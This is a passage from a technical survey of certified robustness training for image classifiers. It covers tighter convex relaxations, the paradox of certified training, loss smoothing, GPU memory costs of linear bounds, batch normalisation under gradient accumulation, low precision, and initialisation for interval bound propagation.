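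These estimates could be too high, because training could skip some of PRIMA's refinements and use a GPU solver. But they exclude the gradient computation, which would add time. A solver 100 times as fast would still need over five months for the CIFAR-10 run.

No published training run appears to use multi-neuron constraints. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) states that existing work on certified training focuses on single-neuron relaxations, and a revision that cites work from 2026 keeps this statement. The paper suggests that multi-neuron training may be more effective, but leaves practical algorithms to future work.

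Differentiability is another obstacle. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) list multi-neuron constraints as non-differentiable. They describe a training method that needs no gradient and could therefore use these constraints, at least for very small networks such as those in aircraft control or medical devices, but they did not test this combination.

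### Semidefinite training, an early attempt

Raghunathan and colleagues did train on a joint relaxation in 2018, but of a different kind. Their semidefinite relaxation uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of units in the network, constrained to have no negative eigenvalues. The entries capture how units vary together, but their number grows with the square of the number of units. For the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network in the table, the matrix would have almost four billion entries.

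Raghunathan and colleagues kept the problem manageable by using networks with a single hidden layer. They also worked with the dual problem, which replaces the constraint on the matrix with a largest-eigenvalue computation. They could then train the weights and dual variables together by gradient descent, but they had to compute an eigenvalue for each pair of classes.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the semidefinite certificate guaranteed an error of at most 35%. In the same year, Wong and colleagues reached 4.48% with linear bounds on a small convolutional network. Part of this difference comes from the network, but the semidefinite method could not simply be applied to a deeper one. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) still describes semidefinite methods as limited to smaller networks, and Müller and colleagues report that a later semidefinite verifier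 took many hours per image.

### What joint relaxations can express

A network that a relaxation bounds exactly would be ideal for certified training, since verification would lose no precision. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which continuous piecewise-linear functions such networks can compute. For every convex function of this kind with a single input, there is a network that the triangle relaxation and CROWN can bound exactly, but this does not hold for IBP. With multi-neuron relaxations, it holds for every single-input function of this kind, convex or not, and a single-layer network is enough.

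With two inputs, single-neuron relaxations fail on a very simple function. No ReLU network for the maximum of x₁ and x₂ on the unit square has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation. Consider the network

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so its upper line is ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½. Adding x₂ gives ½(x₁ + x₂ + 1), which reaches 1.5 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, although the true maximum is 1. A tighter relaxation can use the constraint that the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ then gives a bound of 1.

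The network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has no second unstable neuron to group it with and also returns 1.5. The useful constraint connects the unstable neuron with the stable neuron that passes on x₂. Mao, Zhang and Vechev therefore define a relaxation that also allows stable neurons in its constraints, and they show that it exactly bounds the maximum of any number of inputs.

Their general results are mixed. Even the tightest convex relaxation of each layer can have arbitrarily large error on some networks, because a layer can map the input box to a set with gaps, which the relaxation fills in. In their example, a hidden layer's outputs (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1), the point halfway between. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 for every output the layer can produce. The relaxation includes (1, 1), so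 its lower bound is at most 0.

Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the entire network at once. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove this by inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged between the two parts of the network, until the parts are too far apart for the relaxation to cover both.

Every continuous, piecewise linear function can be represented by some ReLU network that a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. Single-neuron relaxations lack this property for functions with two or more inputs. However, the proof builds the network by adding layers that clip the output to its exact range, so the range must be known in advance. The proof does not show that gradient descent would find such a network or that the network would be small.

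The advantage of multi-neuron relaxations over interval bounds is also smaller than it may seem. Jovanović and colleagues cite an earlier proof that networks with interval certificates can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Interval bounds therefore do not rule out accurate certified networks in principle, and their poor results in practice must come from network size or training.

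### Tighter bounds often train worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues tested whether tighter relaxations do better on networks small enough that computing time doesn't rule them out. They used each of five single-neuron relaxations for both training and verification. The table gives the certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with a three-layer convolutional network, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with a four-layer one. They measured tightness on an MNIST network with standard training, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the perturbation radius.

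| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | no |
| Parallel lines | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | no |

Wong and Kolter used the relaxation with parallel lines. The hBox relaxation handles linear layers and stable ReLUs exactly but uses interval bounds for unstable ReLUs. CROWN-IBP here uses linear bounds for the final layer throughout training, without the usual shift to interval bounds.

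IBP had the loosest bounds and the highest accuracy in both columns. A tighter relaxation beat IBP in only one of the six combinations of dataset and network, a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%. Jovanović and colleagues call this pattern the paradox of certified training.

This is a paradox because tighter bounds cannot do worse if training finds the best weights. If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, then for any given weights it certifies every image that the looser one does, so its highest possible certified accuracy is at least as high. This argument applies to hBox and IBP, yet training with hBox produced the worse network, so the problem must lie in the search for good weights.

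Jovanović and colleagues trace the difficulty to two properties of the training loss, discontinuity and sensitivity. CROWN's loss is discontinuous because of how CROWN chooses the lower line. Balauca and colleagues illustrate this with the one-neuron network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a trainable weight. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN uses a flat lower line, which gives a lower bound of 1 on y. For w between 0 and 1, it uses a line with slope 1, which gives a lower bound of w. The bound drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past 0, although the true minimum of y is 1 on both sides.

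If the training objective is to raise this bound and w is 0.1, the gradient points towards larger w, although a small decrease in w would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1. A real network has many unstable neurons, each of which can cause such a jump, and backward substitution combines their effects.

The relaxation with parallel lines has no jumps, but its loss is sensitive to small changes in the weights. The slope of its lines is u/(u − l), and both u and l depend on the weights of earlier layers. When Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by a multiple δ of the gradient, the interval bounds changed as a piecewise linear function of δ. With parallel lines or CROWN, the bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ whose degree can multiply from layer to layer.

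For a network with five linear layers of 100 neurons each, the formula gives a worst-case degree of 5.4 billion. The actual curves may be less complex, but high-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

Lee and colleagues published a related explanation in 2021, based on how smooth the loss is. Jovanović and colleagues say that this explanation assumes a continuous loss and so cannot account for the results of hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP.

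The five relaxations differ in many ways, so comparing them does not prove that discontinuity causes the poor results. Jovanović and colleagues tested this more directly on MNIST with two modified versions of interval bounds. The first widened every neuron's range by 1 on each side before each ReLU. The second widened it by an amount between 0 and 1 that jumped as the weights changed, so its bounds were always at least as tight. With few jumps, the second version reached a certified accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 80.0% for the first. With 1,000 times as many jumps, its certified accuracy fell to 57.0%, although the bounds were about as tight as before.

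They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, for example by replacing CROWN's switch between lower lines with a gradual change. Improving one property usually made another worse, and none of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues change the loss instead of the relaxation. Their method, Gaussian loss smoothing, adds random noise to the network's weights and minimises the average loss over the noise. They prove that this average is continuous and differentiable even where the original loss has jumps, and that its local optima are less pronounced. The noise has to be large enough to smooth out bad local optima without moving or removing the good ones.

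Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so they estimated its gradient in two ways. One method, PGPE, computes the loss with a random change added to the weights and again with the same change subtracted, then compares the two. It repeats this for 128 changes and combines them so that those with the largest difference in loss count most. PGPE does not need the gradient of the relaxation, but each step requires 256 evaluations of the loss.

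The other method, RGS, computes ordinary gradients at randomly changed weights and averages them. Balauca and colleagues used two gradients per step, so RGS takes about twice as long as ordinary training with the same relaxation. They report that RGS is up to 40 times as fast as PGPE, and counting loss evaluations gives a similar ratio. If an ordinary training step takes as long as three loss evaluations, PGPE takes about 85 times as long as ordinary training, or 43 times as long as RGS.

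The next table shows the certified accuracy of a three-layer convolutional network. Balauca and colleagues used DeepPoly, which is listed as CROWN because the two relaxations are mathematically identical. They verified all the networks with MN-BaB, so the results do not depend on how well the verifier matches the training method.

| Setting | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
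|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP did better than CROWN in every setting with ordinary training but worse in every setting with PGPE, which supports the view that the shape of the loss causes the paradox. Ordinary IBP training still gave the best result at both larger radii, and at 8/255 smoothing reduced CROWN's accuracy.

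Balauca and colleagues partly blame PGPE. Its 128 random changes explore only 128 directions at a time, while even a small network has many thousands of weights. They also had to use short training schedules with little tuning. On an even smaller network, they tried a tighter relaxation called α-CROWN, which optimises the lower lines. It certified 85.15% of MNIST images at ε = 0.1, compared with 85.00% for CROWN.

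RGS made it possible to train five-layer networks at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%, compared with 53.81% for MTL-IBP on the same network. On a wider version with 1.25 million parameters, the lead over MTL-IBP grew from 1.10 to 2.98 percentage points (59.34% against 56.36%). On TinyImageNet, CROWN with RGS certified 19.73% and MTL-IBP 18.07%.

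It is less clear why RGS works. In the one-neuron example, the gradient with respect to w is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, so no average of them reflects the drop in loss at the jump. PGPE detects the drop because it compares losses from both sides. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not give the true gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps. The success of RGS is therefore weak evidence that jumps were the main problem.

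CROWN also beat IBP without smoothing in these experiments, certifying 53.16% of CIFAR-10 images on the five-layer network at radius 2/255, compared with 45.36% for IBP. The paradox therefore depends on the radius and the network as well as the relaxation.

Smoothing does not make the bounds faster to compute. Balauca and colleagues considered CNN7 impractical because evaluating CROWN on it takes too long, with or without RGS. A larger network can make up for looser bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP certified 64.41% of images in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, about five percentage points more than the best five-layer network trained with CROWN. On TinyImageNet, CNN7 trained with plain IBP certified 19.82%, slightly more than the smaller network trained with CROWN and RGS.

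### CROWN-IBP and IBP on the same network

CROWN-IBP with loss fusion is fast enough to train CNN7, so comparing it with IBP shows whether a moderately tighter bound is worth the extra time on a larger network. The table gives certified accuracies from CTBENCH and training times as multiples of IBP's.

| Setting | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN-IBP, time ÷ IBP | MTL-IBP, time ÷ IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
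| MNIST 0.1 | 98.26% | 98.21% | 98.37% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 93.80% | 93.90% | 93.90% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 55.99% | 57.11% | 64.41% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 35.28% | 32.59% | 35.41% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 19.82% | 22.14% | 27.73% | 3.0 | 2.2 |

CROWN-IBP beat IBP in three of the five settings, so tighter bounds do not always train worse networks. The MNIST differences are only five and ten test images. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP gained 2.3 percentage points over IBP and also certified more images than SABR (20.96%) and TAPS (21.58%). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it scored 2.7 points below IBP. Xu and colleagues had reported a slightly higher 33.38% for that setting, which is still below IBP.

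On MNIST at 0.3, Jovanović and colleagues found CROWN-IBP more than 11 points behind IBP, but in CTBENCH the two are nearly equal. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues used a larger network, tuned the settings for each method, and verified with MN-BaB. Any of these changes could have closed the gap, so the size of the paradox in the earlier experiments partly depended on how the networks were trained and tested.

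Regularisation, the pressure that loose bounds put on a network to keep its interval radii small, may explain why CROWN-IBP did well at 1/255 and badly at 8/255. Discontinuity and sensitivity do not easily explain the difference, since the CROWN-IBP loss has both properties at any radius. Mao and colleagues measured the regularisation effect by comparing the width of the interval bounds with that of the tightest possible bounds on a locally linear version of the network.

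At small radii, the networks with the least regularisation had the highest certified accuracy. At large radii, regularisation and certified accuracy had no clear relationship, and Mao and colleagues warn that reducing regularisation in the wrong way can lower accuracy. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require stronger regularisation, which would explain why ordinary IBP training still performed better in their experiments even after smoothing.

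MTL-IBP uses a similar amount of extra time to run an attack instead of computing tighter bounds, with better results. It certified more images than CROWN-IBP in four of five settings and the same number in the fifth. On TinyImageNet, its certified accuracy was 5.6 points higher and it took a quarter less time to train.

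## GPU memory: what fills it and how training is made to fit

Training stops with an error if it needs more memory than the GPU has. Interval bounds rarely cause this, but linear bounds often do because the memory their coefficients take up is proportional to the number of classes.

### Sizes for one layer

CNN7's first convolution applies 64 filters to each 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, which gives 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 neurons. With a batch of 128 images and 4 bytes per number (the usual 32-bit format), storing one value per neuron takes 65,536 × 128 × 4 bytes, or 34 MB. The table compares this with the memory that different bounds need for the same layer.

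| What the program stores | Images | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary values, one per neuron | 128 | 34 MB |
| Interval bounds, two per neuron | 128 | 67 MB |
| Linear coefficients, one fused loss | 128 | 34 MB |
| Linear coefficients, 10 classes | 128 | 336 MB |
| Linear coefficients, 200 classes | 128 | 6.7 GB |
| Linear coefficients, 1,000 classes | 128 | 33.6 GB |
| Forward mode, one coefficient per input value | 1 | 0.8 GB |
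| Full CROWN, between two such layers | 1 | 17 GB |

The entries for linear coefficients give the size of one matrix A, which has a row for each output that CROWN-IBP bounds. They use the same layer size for any number of classes, but datasets with more classes usually have larger images. With TinyImageNet images cropped to 56 × 56 pixels, the layer has about three times as many neurons, and the matrix for 200 classes takes about 21 GB.

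Full CROWN also needs a row for each hidden neuron. Between two layers of 65,536 neurons, the matrix has 4.3 billion entries, and a batch of 128 images would need 2.2 TB. Lyu and colleagues point out that CROWN's memory use grows with the largest product of two layer widths. Earlier tests used networks with at most several thousand neurons per hidden layer, too few for memory to be much of a problem. With 5,000 neurons per layer, the matrix takes only 100 MB per image. On a small four-layer convolutional network, CROWN needed more than 12 GB for one CIFAR-10 image.

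Forward mode and the similar LBP store a coefficient for each of the 3,072 input values instead. The coefficients for the lower and upper functions together take 1.6 GB per image, or about 206 GB for the batch. Verifying one image at a time is therefore manageable, but training on the batch takes far more memory than a single GPU has.

### What the gradient pass needs

A verifier that only computes bounds can reuse most of the memory that holds its coefficient matrices. The backward algorithm in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* clears each matrix as soon as it has computed the next one, so the largest matrix determines peak memory. During training, the program has to keep these matrices until it has computed the gradient, so their total size across all layers determines the peak.

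For interval bounds, the gradient with respect to a layer's weights depends on the layer's input midpoints and radii, so the program keeps both, which takes 67 MB for the example layer. It must also record which bounds were positive at each ReLU, but this takes only one bit per bound.

For linear bounds, the relevant step is Aₖ₋₁ = AₖDₖWₖ, where Dₖ holds the slopes of the lines around the ReLUs. Write Bₖ for the product AₖDₖ, and G for the gradient of the loss with respect to Aₖ₋₁. Then:

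- the gradient with respect to the weights Wₖ is BₖᵀG, so the program needs Bₖ;
- the gradient with respect to Bₖ is GWₖᵀ;
- the gradient with respect to the slopes is the entry-by-entry product of Aₖ and GWₖᵀ, so the program also needs Aₖ.

The slopes need a gradient because they depend on the weights of earlier layers. A simple program therefore stores two coefficient matrices per layer, in addition to the interval bounds. For the example layer, these matrices take 0.7 GB with 10 classes and 13.4 GB with 200. With 1,000 classes they take 67 GB, so two such layers would not fit on an 80 GB GPU.

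Multiplying by Dₖ takes one operation per coefficient, whereas multiplying by Wₖ takes hundreds or thousands. A program can therefore halve this memory with little extra computation by storing only Aₖ and recomputing Bₖ when needed.

### Measured memory on four GPUs

Xu and colleagues also recorded memory use in their timing runs. The table gives the total in GB across all four GPUs, which had a combined 44 GB.

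| Dataset and network | Ordinary | IBP | Linear, separate margins | Linear, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: CNN7 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 20.5 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10: DenseNet | 6.6 | 16.8 | out of memory | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet | 7.2 | 13.5 | out of memory | 22.0 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNeXt | 4.7 | 11.3 | 43.7 | 18.6 |
| TinyImageNet: CNN7 | 4.2 | 7.1 | out of memory | 10.6 |
| TinyImageNet: DenseNet | 8.6 | 20.6 | out of memory | 34.8 |
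| TinyImageNet: WideResNet | 10.9 | 24.1 | out of memory | 39.1 |
| TinyImageNet: ResNeXt | 4.3 | 7.1 | out of memory | 11.7 |

The CIFAR-10 batches had 256 images. For TinyImageNet, the table's caption gives a batch size of 100, but the paper's main text gives 256 for all settings. The correct size must be 100, because the appendix reports that the largest batches that fitted in memory with fusion were 120 images for DenseNet and 110 for WideResNet.

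These totals understate how much memory the bounds need for each image. Ordinary training of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 used 4.4 GB for 256 images, yet 9,500 images fitted in 44 GB. If memory grows linearly with the batch, about 3.3 GB of the 4.4 GB doesn't depend on the number of images. This fixed part includes the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages, and some of it is duplicated on every GPU.

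The largest possible batches give a better comparison:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | IBP | Linear, separate margins | Linear, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: CNN7 | 9,500 | 3,000 | 600 | 1,700 |
| CIFAR-10: DenseNet | 2,500 | 800 | 150 | 400 |
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet | 3,000 | 1,000 | 160 | 550 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNeXt | 4,000 | 1,200 | 260 | 700 |
| TinyImageNet: CNN7 | 3,600 | 1,100 | 12 | 600 |
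| TinyImageNet: DenseNet | 800 | 240 | none | 120 |
| TinyImageNet: WideResNet | 600 | 200 | none | 110 |
| TinyImageNet: ResNeXt | 3,200 | 900 | 12 | 500 |

Judging by these batch sizes, an image takes 3.0 to 3.6 times as much memory with IBP as with ordinary training. A factor of about three makes sense, because the program also runs the unchanged image through the network and so keeps three values per neuron instead of one. Fused linear bounds take 5.5 to 6.7 times as much memory as ordinary training, with no clear difference between 10 classes and 200 classes.

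With separate margins, the factor is 15 to 19 on CIFAR-10 and around 300 for CNN7 on TinyImageNet. This growth is consistent with the number of rows. On CIFAR-10, going from one row to ten raises CNN7's factor from 5.6 to 15.8, or about 1.1 per row. At that rate, another 190 rows would raise it to about 230, which leaves room for 15 TinyImageNet images across four GPUs. Divided equally, that is three whole images per GPU, or 12 in total, which is the number Xu and colleagues could fit.

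The measured memory is also larger than the minimum given by the formulas. CNN7 has about 230,000 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10 if its third convolution halves the height and width, an assumption consistent with the 32,768 inputs that Shi and colleagues give for a fully connected layer. With ten classes, two coefficient matrices per layer would take 18 MB per image. Based on the largest batches, separate margins took about 59 MB more per image than IBP. Some of the difference probably comes from batch normalisation, which adds a step with its own matrices, and from the program separating positive and negative coefficients at each ReLU.

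More recent comparisons give less detail. Mao and colleagues used batches of 256 images on MNIST and 128 on the other datasets, but do not report memory use. Scaling up the older measurements gives a rough estimate that an 80 GB GPU should hold between 22 and 29 TinyImageNet images with separate margins, so a batch of 100 would need four or five such GPUs.

### Smaller batches and more GPUs

Using fewer images per batch is the simplest way to save memory, but it uses the GPU less efficiently. With IBP, an epoch of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 took 22 seconds at 256 images per batch and 11 seconds at 3,000. For fused linear bounds, the time fell only from 33 to 28 seconds as the batch grew from 256 to 1,700 images. However, a batch of 3,000 gives 17 weight updates per epoch, compared with 196 for a batch of 256, so training may need more epochs or a different learning rate.

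Xu and colleagues trained with 256 images per batch on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, they used 120, or 110 for WideResNet. These were also the largest fused batches that fit in memory for DenseNet and WideResNet, so memory probably determined the choice.

A batch can be split across several GPUs without reducing its size. Each GPU holds a copy of the weights, processes its share of the images and contributes its gradients to a common update. This takes more hardware and some communication between the GPUs. Xu and colleagues used four GPUs, and note that Zhang and colleagues had used 32 TPU cores with up to 512 GB of memory, almost 12 times as much, for experiments with CROWN-IBP.

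Splitting by image does not help when a single image needs more memory than a GPU has. With separate margins on TinyImageNet, DenseNet and WideResNet ran out of memory even with one image on each GPU. The program would have to divide the network or the classes instead.

Dividing the classes is possible because CROWN's rows do not depend on one another. The loss log(1 + Σ exp(−bᵢ)) combines all the margin bounds bᵢ, but its gradient with respect to one of them is simply

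−exp(−bᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(−bⱼ))

A program could first compute all the bounds in small groups without storing anything for the gradient. It would then know these factors and could go through the groups again, adding up the gradients. With ten groups of 20 classes, each coefficient matrix for the example layer would shrink from 6.7 GB to 0.7 GB. However, the program would have to compute every row a second time, and it would still do the work for 200 classes that fusion avoids.

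### Gradient accumulation and batch normalisation

Gradient accumulation divides a batch into sub-batches, processes them one at a time and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. Memory use depends only on the sub-batch. If no layer mixes information between images, the result matches that of the whole batch, apart from rounding, because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. Using eight sub-batches of 16 images would reduce the 6.7 GB matrix to 0.8 GB.

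Batch normalisation mixes information between images. For each neuron or channel, it subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, then applies a trained scale and shift. Shi and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation from unchanged images and use them for the bounds as well. This makes each normalisation layer linear and therefore easy to bound, but its coefficients depend on which images are in the batch.

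Suppose a neuron has the values 0, 2, 10 and 12 for the four images in a batch. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 5.1, so the normalised values are −1.2, −0.8, 0.8 and 1.2. If the program processes the first two images separately from the last two, each pair has a standard deviation of 1 and the normalised values become −1, 1, −1 and 1. The following ReLU is now active for the second image instead of the third.

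The bounds change too. An interval radius of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.1 when the program divides it by 5.1 but stays at 0.5 when it divides by 1. Random sub-batches rarely differ this much, but smaller sub-batches give less reliable statistics.

Mao and colleagues found this error in earlier implementations of certified training, which used the statistics of each sub-batch. They argue that it makes gradient accumulation ineffective, because the quality of the statistics depends heavily on the number of images. Their library uses statistics from the full batch instead. One way to organise such a step is:

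1. Run all the unchanged images through the network and record the mean and standard deviation at each normalisation layer.
2. Compute the bound-based loss and its gradient for each sub-batch, using the recorded statistics.
3. Add up the gradients and update the weights once.

The images must go through step 1 together, because the statistics of later layers depend on how earlier layers normalised the whole batch. This pass needs little memory, since the program can discard each layer's values after computing the next. A forward pass takes roughly a third of an ordinary training step, so it adds at most about a sixth to an IBP step of 2T and a twelfth to a fused CROWN-IBP step of 4T. Mao and colleagues describe the overhead as slim.

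The result can still differ slightly from training on an undivided batch. Part of the gradient normally passes through the mean and standard deviation, because each image affects how the network normalises the others. If the program treats the recorded statistics as constants in step 2, it leaves out this part of the gradient.

Mao and colleagues also corrected a second error, which does not depend on accumulation. Some programs used running averages from earlier batches for the adversarial attack and the bound-based loss, but the current batch's statistics for the ordinary loss. The two losses therefore applied to slightly different networks, which made them hard to combine. Their library uses the same statistics for all parts of a step.

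It is unclear how much these errors reduce accuracy, because Mao and colleagues also retuned the training settings and say that the effects cannot be fully separated. In one case, IBP on MNIST at 0.3, they ran the published settings in their own library and got a certified accuracy of 93.18%, compared with the published 93.1%. Retuning raised it to 93.8%. This suggests that the errors had a small effect in that run, but it is little evidence about training with tiny sub-batches.

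### Recomputing values instead of storing them

Gradient checkpointing also saves memory, by keeping the values of only a few layers and recomputing the others during the gradient pass. It leaves the batch and the loss unchanged. In ordinary training, it adds about one forward pass, which makes a step about a third longer. The recomputation has to use the same normalisation statistics as the original pass, or the gradient will be wrong.

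The same method works for linear bounds. Suppose a network has 200 classes and six layers like the one in the example. A program that stores one coefficient matrix per layer needs 40 GB for them. If it keeps only A₆ and A₃, it can recompute A₂ and A₁ from A₃ when the gradient pass needs them. It then discards A₃, A₂ and A₁ and recomputes A₅ and A₄ from A₆. At most four matrices are in memory at once, which takes 27 GB.

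For networks as shallow as CNN7, recomputation cannot save much more than this, because the gradient pass always needs at least one full matrix with a row for every class. Fusion reduces that matrix from 6.7 GB to 34 MB and also takes less time. Recomputation is more useful for deep networks with fused or interval bounds, where memory use depends mostly on the number of layers.

### Lower precision and rounding

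Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory each matrix uses. GPUs commonly support two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16. Float16 is more precise but cannot represent numbers above 65,504, while bfloat16 has about the same range as 32-bit numbers.

Rounding can invalidate a bound. If a neuron can reach 1.003, bfloat16 rounds this upper bound to 1, and the true value can then lie outside the computed interval. 32-bit numbers have the same problem on a much smaller scale. To guarantee valid bounds, a program has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up in every operation.

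As with SingleProp and random projections, an invalid bound during training does not affect the validity of the final certificate. Rounding in the final verifier is more serious because the verifier's bounds are the proof.

Low precision can still make training worse. Between 0.5 and 1, consecutive bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so a perturbation radius of 1/255 is about one rounding step. If the program stores lower and upper bounds, rounding can double the width of a narrow interval or reduce it to zero. Storing a midpoint and a radius instead avoids some of this error, because the radius is rounded relative to its own size.

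Float16 resolves small radii better, but large bounds can exceed its range. The interval loss that De Palma and colleagues measured on an untrained CNN7 is 13 times the largest float16 number. Loss fusion overflows at even smaller bounds because it exponentiates the margin bounds. exp(u) overflows once u exceeds about 11 in float16 or about 88 in 32-bit floats, so a float16 program would have to rescale the exponentials before adding them.

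Neither Xu and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues report experiments with 16-bit numbers. A cautious option would be to store only the coefficient matrices in 16 bits and keep the interval bounds in 32. For the example layer with 200 classes, this would save 3.4 GB per matrix, while storing the interval bounds in 16 bits as well would save only another 34 MB.

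## Long training schedules and repeated tuning runs

A training step with interval bounds takes only about twice as long as an ordinary one, but until 2021 the best certified networks for CIFAR-10 needed 2,000 to 3,200 epochs of training. Much of that time was warm-up. Shi and colleagues identified two reasons the warm-up took so long and cut the whole schedule to 160 epochs. Researchers still have to repeat the run with many settings to find good ones, which can multiply the total computation by a hundred or more.

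### Why the radius has to rise slowly

With random initial weights, interval bounds widen at almost every layer. Suppose each neuron in a layer has n incoming weights, and the layer's input ranges have average width d (upper bound minus lower bound). A neuron's range has width Σ|wⱼ|dⱼ, so the average width after the layer is n · E|W| · d, where E|W| is the average absolute value of a weight.

The ReLU that follows halves the average width. Random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so, leaving out the biases, a range with midpoint c and width D is exactly as likely as one with midpoint −c and the same width. After the ReLU, the widths of these two ranges add up to

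ReLU(c + D/2) − ReLU(c − D/2) + ReLU(−c + D/2) − ReLU(−c − D/2)

For any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. The outer two terms therefore together equal c + D/2, and the inner two together equal −c + D/2. The total is D, or D/2 per range.

From one layer to the next, the average width grows by the factor

(n/2) · E|W|

Shi and colleagues call this factor the difference gain. At a gain of 1, the bounds keep the same width from layer to layer.

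Ordinary initialisation methods choose weights of a size proportional to 1/√n. In an ordinary forward pass, partial cancellation keeps a sum of n such terms about the same size for any n. Interval widths do not cancel, so their sum grows with √n. For Xavier initialisation, a common default, Shi and colleagues give a gain of √n/4. This corresponds to weights drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, whose average absolute value is 1/(2√n). (The textbook version of Xavier initialisation also depends on the number of outputs.)

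The gains for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 are:

| Layer | Incoming weights per neuron, n | Gain, √n/4 |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 27 | 1.3 |
| Second and third convolutions | 576 | 6.0 |
| Fourth and fifth convolutions | 1,152 | 8.5 |
| Hidden fully connected layer | 32,768 | 45.25 |

No ReLU comes before the first convolution, so the width there grows by 2.6 instead of 1.3. Multiplying the factors for all six layers gives about 305,000. At ε = 8/255, each pixel's range is 0.063 wide, and the ranges in the last hidden layer would be about 19,000 wide without batch normalisation.

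Bounds this wide give almost no information about the image and produce a very large loss, which can make training diverge or get stuck in a degenerate solution, such as a network that gives every image the same scores. In this calculation the widths are proportional to ε, so a very small ε keeps them manageable while the weights adapt. Shi and colleagues describe a long warm-up as a compute-intensive way to find better initial weights for training at the full radius. Their schedule raises ε exponentially for the first quarter of the warm-up and linearly after that, which keeps ε small for longer at the start.

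Other standard initialisations have even higher gains. For n = 32,768, the orthogonal initialisation that Gowal and colleagues used has a gain of 72, and the two versions of Kaiming initialisation have gains of 102 and 111. Replacing Xavier with Kaiming initialisation in a 160-epoch IBP run raised the verified error from 67.01% to 68.07%.

### The drift towards inactive neurons

The second problem is that gradient descent pushes many neurons toward inactivity during training. After the ReLU, an inactive neuron's range has zero width, while an active neuron's range keeps its full width, so making neurons inactive is an easy way to tighten interval bounds.

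A neuron that is inactive for nearly every image contributes nothing to the classification, and no gradient passes through it to reactivate it. Shi and colleagues found that 91% of the neurons in a CNN7 network without batch normalisation were inactive at the end of training and 7% were active. The imbalance was worse after a short warm-up.

Early papers dealt with both problems by training for a long time. Gowal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues trained their large CIFAR-10 networks for 3,200 epochs. Xu and colleagues used 2,000, of which Shi and colleagues count 900 as warm-up, with 100 epochs of ordinary training followed by 800 in which ε rises. Training on MNIST was much shorter, at 100 epochs for Gowal and colleagues and 200 for Zhang and colleagues.

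Training length also depended on the relaxation. In one set-up, Jovanović and colleagues trained for 2,200 epochs and raised ε over 1,100 of them. With hBox, parallel lines and CROWN, they trained for 100 epochs and found that longer training did not improve the results.

### Initialisation, batch normalisation and regularisers

Shi and colleagues made three changes to IBP training. They began with the initial weights, which they drew from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

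σ = √(2π)/n

The average absolute value of such a weight is σ√(2/π), or 2/n, so the gain is exactly 1 for every n. For the fully connected layer with n = 32,768, this makes the weights about 40 times smaller than under Xavier initialisation. In networks with shortcut connections, adding a layer's input to its output doubles the width of the ranges, so the program also halves the weights that follow.

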